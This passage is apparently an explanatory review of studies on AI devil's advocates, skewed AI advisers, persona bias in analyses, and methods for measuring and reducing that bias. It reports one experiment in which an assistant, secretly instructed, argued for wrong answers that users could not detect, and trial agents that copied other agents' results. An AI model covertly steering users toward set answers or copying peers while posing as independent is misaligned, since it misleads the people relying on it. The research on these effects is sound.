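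Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that a devil's advocate did not significantly improve the number or quality of solutions people proposed, even when the group knew that the advocate believed the arguments. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice who always typed the same script. The accomplice either simply disagreed or played devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. In the second case, the group knew that the accomplice agreed with the script, knew the opposite, or knew nothing about the accomplice's view. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Their solutions were more numerous and better only when the accomplice had simply disagreed.

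Nemeth argues that people treat a role-player differently because they can't change the mind of someone playing a part. Discounting the objection is also sensible, since an appointed advocate, unlike a colleague who risks a quarrel, would have objected to any plan. But answering the advocate's arguments one by one gives a group practice in defending its own plan, which may be how an assigned objection strengthens the original view.

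*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) measured which information groups look for before they decide, which is a little closer to a decision than a list of thoughts or solutions. The participants were 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three had favoured the same option beforehand, and in others they had disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy did. Confidence helped explain the effect, presumably because people who meet real disagreement become less sure of themselves.

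Real disagreement can help a group even when every member starts out wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) used a task in which each member has different information and the group can identify the best option only by combining it. Groups whose members disagreed beforehand solved the task more often, even if none of them had favoured the right option.

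Appointed advocates can still be useful. The management researcher Roberto (2012) reports in a blog post that groups with an appointed advocate performed much better than groups without one. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups divide money between two alternatives over several decisions. Groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less prone to keep backing a losing choice. So an appointed advocate may well be better than no dissent, but worse than a colleague who really disagrees.

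### AI dissenters in human groups

An AI devil's advocate is always assigned the role, but it has no career to protect and can object as often as its prompt requires.

The best result so far comes from a trial that combined devil's advocacy with other help. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three strangers to pick the best of three candidates for a university post. Each person saw six ratings per candidate, four that the whole group saw and two that only they saw, and each person's ratings pointed to a different candidate. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat without having seen the ratings. It could post a summary, encourage a quiet member to speak, or argue for another candidate if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It wrote either to the whole group or to each member privately.

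Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (33%) chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (57%) with it, whether the messages were public or private. Nearly all participants also received summaries, so the improvement can't be attributed to the devil's advocate alone.

The result is also harder to interpret because a group counted as right only if all three members voted for the right candidate. The score therefore depended on agreement as well as accuracy, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Groups that received private messages from the AI revealed 1.9 pieces of private information about the right candidate, hardly more than the 1.7 revealed by groups without the AI. Yet they did just as well as groups that received public messages and revealed 2.3 pieces. Part of the AI's contribution may have been to help people settle on an answer, even though its role was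 to play devil's advocate.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an earlier and much larger trial in which 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose a city for a sporting event, again with the information divided among them. Some groups had no facilitator, some got a single message asking them to share information, and others had a human or GPT-4o as facilitator. With GPT-4o as facilitator, people shared more of what they knew, but neither kind of facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

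Strangers in a chat also have no boss to fear. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, added one. Each of their 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors could award the junior a bonus. They discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire, with instructions that led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one. Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, it also passed on objections that the junior had sent it privately, reworded as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel. The juniors' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows:

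| | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors liked having an AI that argued with the seniors but disliked having it speak on their behalf. Final decisions followed the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. Neither task had a right answer, so the trial cannot show whether any decision improved.

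One senior said of the AI, "I just kind of ignored it". This suggests another way to read Nemeth's result. The relayed objections were real and might have had some influence if a colleague had made them openly, but the seniors received them as the output of a machine assigned to object. Only 12 juniors used each version, so the ratings are rough. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports similar benefits from AI counterarguments, but apparently from the same 12 groups, so it does not independently confirm the finding.

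People who work alone can also ask an AI for criticism. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) had 45 design students redesign a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. Between two rounds of work, 15 students reviewed their own proposals, 15 worked through a written guide to conflicts between the people affected, and 15 received eight objections from an AI speaking for groups such as city staff or older residents.

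The students then edited 0.5, 1.6 and 1.9 of their ideas on average. Both kinds of help led to more edits than unaided review, but the difference between the AI and the written guide was not significant, so much of the benefit may not require a persona. Nobody judged whether the second designs were better than the first. For evidence on decisions, Han and Martelaro cite an earlier trial by Chiang and colleagues, in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' risk predictions under some conditions.

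In the design study, students could mark parts of their proposal as closed to further criticism. Of the 15 students, 11 did so, in several cases to protect their plan to use a chatbot or other AI. Several students also said they felt more confident because the AI had "tested" their ideas. A board could make the same mistake by choosing which assumptions the devil's advocate may attack and then treating the plan's survival as evidence in its favour.

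### Does a skewed adviser move its user?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied AI advisers that, unlike a devil's advocate, did not announce their role. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer to each question, but participants learned this only at the end.

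For some people the assistant had a record of always arguing for the right answer, and for others a record of always arguing for the wrong one. The table shows how often it persuaded them, depending on whether they found out the correct answer after each conversation:

| | Assistant with a record of being right | Assistant with a record of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer shown each time | 67% | 21% |
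| Correct answer never shown | 38% | 48% |

Only people who saw the correct answers learned to ignore the bad adviser. Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference in the bottom row, so the gap there does not mean that bad advice is more persuasive. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Arguing for the truth helped the assistant only when participants were already very confident in their first answer.

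The questions were deliberately hard. In a trial run, people got 47% of them right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. A director who knows the business well might therefore resist bad advice better. But the bottom row is closer to a director's situation, since directors rarely learn soon afterwards whether advice on a takeover was right.

An assistant that defends a fixed wrong answer is also an extreme case. A short seller persona gives lower scores, but those scores still contain information about the company, which may help a user more than the skew hurts them. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, a preregistered experiment. They deliberately made one assistant overconfident and inclined to ignore how often similar events happen. People who used it still forecast better than people who had a weaker model that offered no forecasts. This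 shows that a skewed assistant can be better than an unhelpful one, but not that the overconfidence was harmless.

### From AI errors to human forecasts

If millions of people consult the same few models, the models' errors might spread to people who believe they are judging independently. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro first had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 questions that had already been settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

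Part of that correlation is unavoidable. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two sensible forecasters who both give an event a 10% chance will both be off by 0.9 if it happens, even if they share no bias.

Spiro then took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and compared the Metaculus community's forecast just before the launch with its forecast about three months later. The forecasts did move towards those of the models. But people also revise their forecasts as news comes in, and the models, which Spiro questioned in 2025, may have picked up the same news in training. The analysis therefore separated the two influences:

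change in the community's forecast = constant + a × (outcome − earlier forecast) + b × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

If people were copying the models, b should be clearly above zero. The estimate was 0.023, which means that when the models' forecast was 20 percentage points higher than the community's, the community moved towards it by about half a point more than the outcome alone would predict. The 95% interval for that movement runs from half a point away from the models' forecast to one and a half points towards it, so it includes zero.

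This is weak evidence that people resist AI errors. By Spiro's own calculation, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. It covered the first months after ChatGPT's launch, before the three models in the study existed, and nobody recorded which forecasters had used an AI. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to an AI, unlike a manager asking about an unfamiliar market. Their average squared error on the 568 questions was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model.

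The models may have learned some of their errors from people. On technology questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch, the community had overestimated the chance of a "yes" by an average of 25 percentage points, almost exactly as much as the models did. Across five subjects, the community's errors and the models' errors correlated at 0.87. Five subjects is a very small sample, and only 16 of the earlier questions were about technology. If the pattern is real, people who ask an AI for a second opinion may get an answer that repeats their own bias and take it for confirmation.

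### What the user cannot see

A user advised by an AI "chief risk officer" sees the title and the text, but often not the instructions the AI was given. Researchers have tested parts of this situation on people.

Titles are the least studied part of a persona. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), 285 people rated advice in these three styles, with a correct label, a false one or none. Without labels, they were not significantly more inclined to rely on expert-style than on AI-style advice, and neither correct nor false labels significantly changed this. These were stated intentions, which can differ from behaviour. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as AI advice, but relied on it just as much. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people followed AI advisers 83%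 of the time and human advisers 65%, but the AI and human advisers also argued differently, so the label may not be the reason.

None of these experiments compared the same AI giving the same advice with and without a professional title. They also did not test AI doubles of real executives, although employees might find an objection especially hard to ignore in their boss's voice.

The evidence on hidden instructions is better, because participants in Jones and colleagues' study did not know that the assistant had been told what to argue. Without feedback, they could not tell a good adviser from a bad one. But those instructions specified an answer, whereas an instruction to be sceptical of management is subtler. The experiments described here did not test whether users notice or correct for that kind of instruction.

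Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) also tested, in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, whether people give extra weight to a case when several AI agents repeat it. They had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five agents, keeping the arguments the same and changing only the number of agents. People felt more pressure to agree with several agents than with one, and their opinions moved further towards the agents' position. A perfectly rational listener would not have moved any further, because the extra agents added no evidence.

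In Song and colleagues' study, five agents were no more persuasive than three, and more people in the five-agent version rejected the arguments and shifted their opinions in the opposite direction. The agents also shared the same opinion on questions of values. The personas in a business panel have different job titles and disagree about some things, which could make them look even more like separate sources. The study did not test that kind of panel, or whether people would discount the additional agents if they knew that all of them came from one model.

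## How can persona skew be measured and reduced?

Anyone who can edit a prompt can measure persona skew by running the same task with and without the persona and checking whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. Reducing the skew is harder, because the best-tested remedy removes most of it in one kind of task but very little in others.

### The persona-swap test

The test has five steps:

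1. Fix the evidence, so that every run gets exactly the same text. When Asaad and colleagues let each investor role search a filing for itself, the typical overlap between the roles' passages was only about 66%.
2. Run a neutral baseline, with the full instructions but no persona.
3. Add the persona and change nothing else. The question, the scale, the output format and the model all stay the same.
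4. Repeat each version several times, always in a new conversation, so that no run can read an earlier answer.
5. Compare the average shift with the scatter between runs.

The last step needs two formulas:

shift = average score with the persona − average score without it

standard error = √(variance with the persona ÷ number of runs + variance without it ÷ number of runs)

The standard error is roughly how far noise alone would typically move the shift. In this invented example, a model scores a supplier's financial health from 0 to 100:

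| | Five runs | Average | Variance | Shift | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 62, 58, 65, 55, 60 | 60 | 14.5 | | |
| Sceptic | 50, 46, 53, 47, 49 | 49 | 7.5 | −11 | 2.1 |
| Head of purchasing | 64, 57, 66, 59, 64 | 62 | 14.5 | +2 | 2.4 |

With five runs of each version, a shift should be at least 2.3 times its standard error to count as evidence of skew. The sceptic's shift is about five times its standard error, so the persona almost certainly lowers the score for this supplier. The head of purchasing's shift is smaller than its standard error and could easily be noise. That persona may still skew the score, because the results are compatible with a true shift of anywhere from about −4 to +8 points. With this much scatter, an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 2 points would require nearly 60 runs of each version.

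Published tests use similar numbers of runs. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) had a model score one image 5,000 times and found that averages became fairly stable at around 50 runs. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each data-science prompt about 100 times. Five runs are enough to detect only a large skew.

Runs still need to be repeated when the random choice of words is switched off. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models write code to analyse twelve years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, ten times for each combination of settings. Identical prompts could produce different results even with the randomness setting at zero. Across all the runs, the estimated relationship varied in size and direction, apparently because the models sorted records and treated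 missing values differently. Most runs produced no significant result, but a few would have led a reader to the opposite conclusion.

Results from one document are also a poor guide to results on the next. With 40 runs of each version, scoring 40 documents once each will usually give a better estimate of a persona's typical skew than scoring one document 40 times, because the average smooths out both the noise and the peculiarities of individual documents. Asaad and colleagues ran each prompt only once per filing, which is reasonable with 3,575 filings but would not be with a single filing.

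The wording of the persona needs testing too. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) conveyed ten personas to models in six ways, including names, explicit statements and past conversations. The method affected which personas appeared to get different treatment. Results from one short seller prompt therefore can't be assumed to hold for short seller personas in general. Including an irrelevant persona, such as one with a favourite colour, may also help show how much of the shift comes simply from adding text.

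The swap test detects differences between two prompts but misses any error they share. If the model overlooks a lawsuit both with and without the persona, the measured shift is zero. Because the evidence is fixed, the test also misses any skew in which documents the persona would choose to read, so a system that lets its personas search for documents needs a second test with search turned on. The test takes a few dozen quick runs for short documents, but each run on a dataset requires a complete analysis.

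### Describing the user instead of assigning a role

The remedy with the best evidence is to move the outlook from the assistant role to a user profile. Asaad and colleagues replaced the short seller role with a profile of a cautious user, kept the passages the same, and calculated how much of the skew this removed:

share removed = 1 − (size of shift with the profile ÷ size of shift with the role)

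On DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, the profile reduced the short seller's shift in the evidence score by 77%, from 0.195 to 0.045. Across the twelve models, this reduction ranged from 51% to 87%, with a median of 73%.

The profile worked less reliably for other roles. Of the 37 combinations of model and role with a shift of at least 0.05, it reduced the shift in 32 and increased it in five. Three of those five involved the momentum trader, and two involved Llama's 8-billion-parameter model.

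The results for the Coca-Cola filing illustrate the remedy. The long-only investor persona had scored its passages +0.20, while the short seller persona had scored the same passages −0.30. With user profiles instead of personas, the evidence scores all fell between +0.10 and +0.20, and every recommendation was to hold. The cautious user's explanation still called the tax dispute a significant risk, but attributed the caution to the user's own concerns. However, the growth investor and the cautious user both got personalised scores of −0.30, which is hard to explain as adaptation to two opposite outlooks.

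Asaad and colleagues describe the role and the profile as the same mindset in two places, but the wording differs. The short-seller role includes instructions to look for trouble, whereas the matching profile only describes what the user gives weight to. Since instructions seem to cause much of the skew in this study, some of the improvement may come from removing them. Testing identical wording in both places would show whether it does.

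The remedy was also much weaker outside finance. In the small checks on DeepSeek-V3.1, the profile removed a median of 32% of the shift for policy reports, 11% for medical studies and 6% for court opinions. Asaad and colleagues argue that the benefit depends on how much room for interpretation a task leaves. This may explain the results for policy reports and court opinions, where roles hardly affected the score, but it doesn't fit the medical studies, where roles shifted the score nearly as much as in finance, yet most of the shift remained.

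Changing the prompt in this way takes almost no effort, but it can remove something the user wanted. If a director wants harsh objections, a neutral analyst who knows that the director is worried may give milder ones than a short seller persona would. The director can still ask for the strongest objections as a separate task.

### Asking for two answers

Another remedy is to ask for separate evidence and personalised scores, as in the filings study. The preference then has a proper place in the output, and anyone can check whether it has affected the wrong answer. Asaad and colleagues measure this with leakage, the share of the profile's total effect that ends up in the evidence score:

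leakage = size of shift in evidence score ÷ (size of shift in evidence score + size of shift in personalised score)

If a profile moves the evidence score by 0.05 and the personalised score by 0.20, leakage is 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.2. Leakage is 0 when the profile moves only the personalised score, and 0.5 when it moves both scores equally, which means the model did not separate them.

Average leakage ranged from 0.05 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.37 for one of the Qwen models. Model size did not predict leakage, since OpenAI's larger open model had a leakage of 0.34 and its smaller one 0.13.

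Leakage is a ratio, so it can mislead if reported without the size of the shift. A profile that moves both the evidence score and the personalised score by 0.01 has a leakage of 0.5 but does no harm. One that moves the evidence score by 0.10 and the personalised score by 0.90 has a leakage of only 0.10, although it moves the evidence score ten times as far.

Asking for two scores does little on its own to prevent skew. In the main experiment, the models always gave both scores, and the assistant roles still shifted the evidence score. To separate the two remedies, Asaad and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, comparing the role and the profile with and without the second score. In both output formats, the shift with the profile was 16% to 39% of the shift with the role, so moving the outlook from the role to the profile reduces the skew even if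 the model gives only one answer. The ablation covered only two of the twelve models.

A stricter separation uses two runs. The first reads the evidence without a persona or a profile, so its reading cannot reflect preferences from either. The second turns that reading into advice for a particular user. This requires one extra run, and the second run may still distort the first one's findings, but the user can compare the two texts.

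### How unusual is a statistical result?

The reader of a finished statistical report usually can't run a swap test, because the analyst has already chosen one path and the others are invisible. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value for this situation. It measures how extreme a reported result is among the acceptable analyses of the same data:

m = 2 × the smaller of these two shares: acceptable analyses with a result at or below the reported one, and those with a result at or above it

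Suppose 15 of 1,000 acceptable analyses give results at least as extreme as the reported one, in the same direction. Then m = 2 × 15 ÷ 1,000 = 0.03. The doubling allows for extreme results in the other direction, as in a two-sided p-value. A result in the middle of the range has an m-value close to 1.

A p-value measures uncertainty due to chance in the data for a given analysis, while an m-value measures uncertainty due to the choice of analysis for a given dataset. One human team in the immigration experiment reported a negative effect that had a z-statistic of −12.2, which is overwhelming by the usual standard, and an m-value of 0.03.

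If researchers picked acceptable analyses at random, 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05. Among 897 estimates by human teams with a stated view on immigration, the share was 13.5%. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human estimates came from types of statistical model that the AI agents had not used, so some results may look extreme only because the comparison set left out similar analyses.

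A small m-value also doesn't mean that a result is wrong. If 985 analyses ignore a serious problem in the data and 15 deal with it, the 15 are the ones to believe. A reader can use the m-value to see that a conclusion depends on an unusual analysis, but somebody still has to judge whether the unusual choices were good.

### Mapping the analyses with opposing personas

Calculating an m-value requires a large set of other acceptable analyses. Miao and colleagues' method for producing one, Agentic Bootstrap, puts persona skew to use:

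1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one.
2. Each persona runs as 20 separate agents, and each agent fits 100 regressions.
3. Software records every regression, including those the agent would not have reported.
4. An AI reviewer removes the analyses with serious errors.
5. The reported result is compared with all those that remain.

Opposing personas are useful here because they explore analyses that a neutral agent might never try. Because every analysis is recorded, the agents' final selection, the other source of skew in these experiments, does not affect the map. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 regressions and cost about $100 in total, and the same map can be used for every published claim about that question.

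The middle 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, from a clearly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. In effect sizes, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own 95% interval. A reader who looks only at the margin of error in one report will therefore seriously underestimate the uncertainty on this question.

The m-value also depends on the mix of personas that produced the map. If all 15 extreme analyses in the example above came from the pro-immigration agents' 300, a map of those 300 alone would give m = 2 × 15 ÷ 300 = 0.10, and a map without them would give 0. No mix of personas is obviously correct, so an m-value is incomplete without a description of the mix.

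The choice of model also matters, but less. Miao and colleagues rebuilt the map with Codex and GPT-5.4. The human results ranked in nearly the same order on both maps (a correlation of 0.93), and 93% of them had m-values on the same side of 0.05. The other 7% is about 63 of the 897 results, which is a lot given that only about 121 were below 0.05 on the first map.

The review also adds uncertainty, because it removed more than a quarter of the regressions and a stricter or more lenient reviewer would leave a different set. Sampling adds further uncertainty. With 1,000 independent analyses, the standard error of an m-value of 0.03 would be about 0.008. But regressions by the same agent resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger. Miao and colleagues calculate it by resampling whole runs.

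Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice, such as the outcome, the sample and the controls. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) also object that any such list can leave out choices that matter, which makes the map understate the uncertainty. They cite Bertran and colleagues, who found that about a third of 1,120 decisions recovered from their agents' work did not fit a fixed list. *ForkSCOPE* instead builds the list from the code the agents wrote, and a person checks unclear cases. This can find choices that nobody anticipated, but it takes expert time and can't find a choice that no agent made.

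### Listing the choices first

Researchers can also map the acceptable analyses without using personas. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) have one agent read a study's data and code and list every analytical decision with its options. A second agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid and decides how to calculate significance. A third agent then runs the combinations of the most important choices, and a fourth checks its code. The first two agents finish before any alternative estimate exists, so they can't favour an option because of its result.

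Gao and Xiao applied this to ten published studies, at a cost of $28 to $96 each. Some conclusions held in none of the combinations, while others held in most. In one study, the conclusion held in 58% of the combinations that used the published outcome definition and 2% of those that used an alternative. Reporting this split is more useful to a reader than a single m-value because it shows which choice determines the result.

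The weak point is the agent that rates the options. In three of the ten studies, it rejected the original authors' main choice, and specialists might disagree with its ratings. An option missing from the list has no influence, as in a map built from personas.

There is also no natural pass mark. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), the same approach produced 62,409 alternative estimates for 324 finance papers. For the average paper, 68% of the estimates had the published direction, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10. Differences in the data may explain some of the disagreement, since the agents reproduced only 42% of the papers' own main estimates. Gao and Xiao also warn that a true effect can lose statistical significance when an analytic choice merely adds noise, and that a credible study's result need not hold in every defensible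 analysis.

### More runs, personas, models or evidence

Repeated runs are informative only if they are independent. In trial runs of Gao and Xiao's experiment with 150 AI analysts, some agents found other agents' results and copied them, so the researchers isolated each agent. The agents completed their analyses independently, then received written reviews from other AI agents. After the reviews, 42% of the agents switched to a different measure, but the spread of results barely changed.

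Then every agent read the five top-rated reports, and the spread within the groups that were converging on a measure fell by 80% to 99%. On the question about trading volume, however, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to counting shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, the agents should have moved in one direction. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the reports. A user who wants to know how much the answers vary should therefore collect all of them before showing any agent another's work.

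Independent runs of a single model can agree because they share a model or instructions, even if their choice isn't the best one. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents on Claude Sonnet chose one type of measure, and every agent on Claude Opus chose another. Fifty runs of Opus alone would have made the choice look obvious. Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two companies, which would help with this problem. But none of Gao and Xiao's 150 agents used a method that 58% of human teams had chosen for similar questions, and more runs would not have revealed the omission. The instructions may have steered the agents away from that method.

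Which addition is worth paying for depends on the problem the user suspects:

| Addition | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More runs of one prompt | Noise | Any skew or habit that every run shares | One run each |
| Opposing personas | How far the prompt can move the conclusion, and overlooked arguments | Errors of the model behind them | A set of runs for each persona |
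| Models from other companies | Habits of one model | Errors that most models share, and gaps in the evidence | A set of runs for each model, and another company that sees the data |
| Further evidence | Omissions in the first source | A model's tendency to misread both sources | Time to find and check it |

A user who has been consulting one persona can most easily improve the analysis by adding a few runs with a neutral prompt. After that, a different model or a new document usually helps more than another persona, because personas on the same model make strongly correlated errors.

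### Publishing the prompts

Bertran and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes an AI analysis should disclose the exact prompts, just as researchers disclose code and data, and should report a range of analyses instead of a single one. A summary of the prompts is not enough. "The agent held pro-immigration views" would fairly summarize one of Miao and colleagues' personas but leave out the advice and repeated reminders that came with the belief.

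A useful record also includes the model version, the settings and the evidence the model received. The full code helps too. Balaji and colleagues point out that scripts often contain decisions missing from the written report.

Disclosing the prompt lets other people run the swap test, but it doesn't measure the skew. It also doesn't show whether the analyst chose among several runs. An analyst could run twenty analyses, publish the most convenient one with its real prompt, and still mislead the reader. The record should therefore state how many runs there were and what each one found.

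Academic researchers lose very little by publishing this record. A company may be less willing, because a prompt for analysing a takeover can reveal its strategy. It can still give the record to the directors who will vote on the deal. Even a complete record becomes less useful once the AI developer updates or withdraws the model, because nobody can then repeat the analysis exactly.
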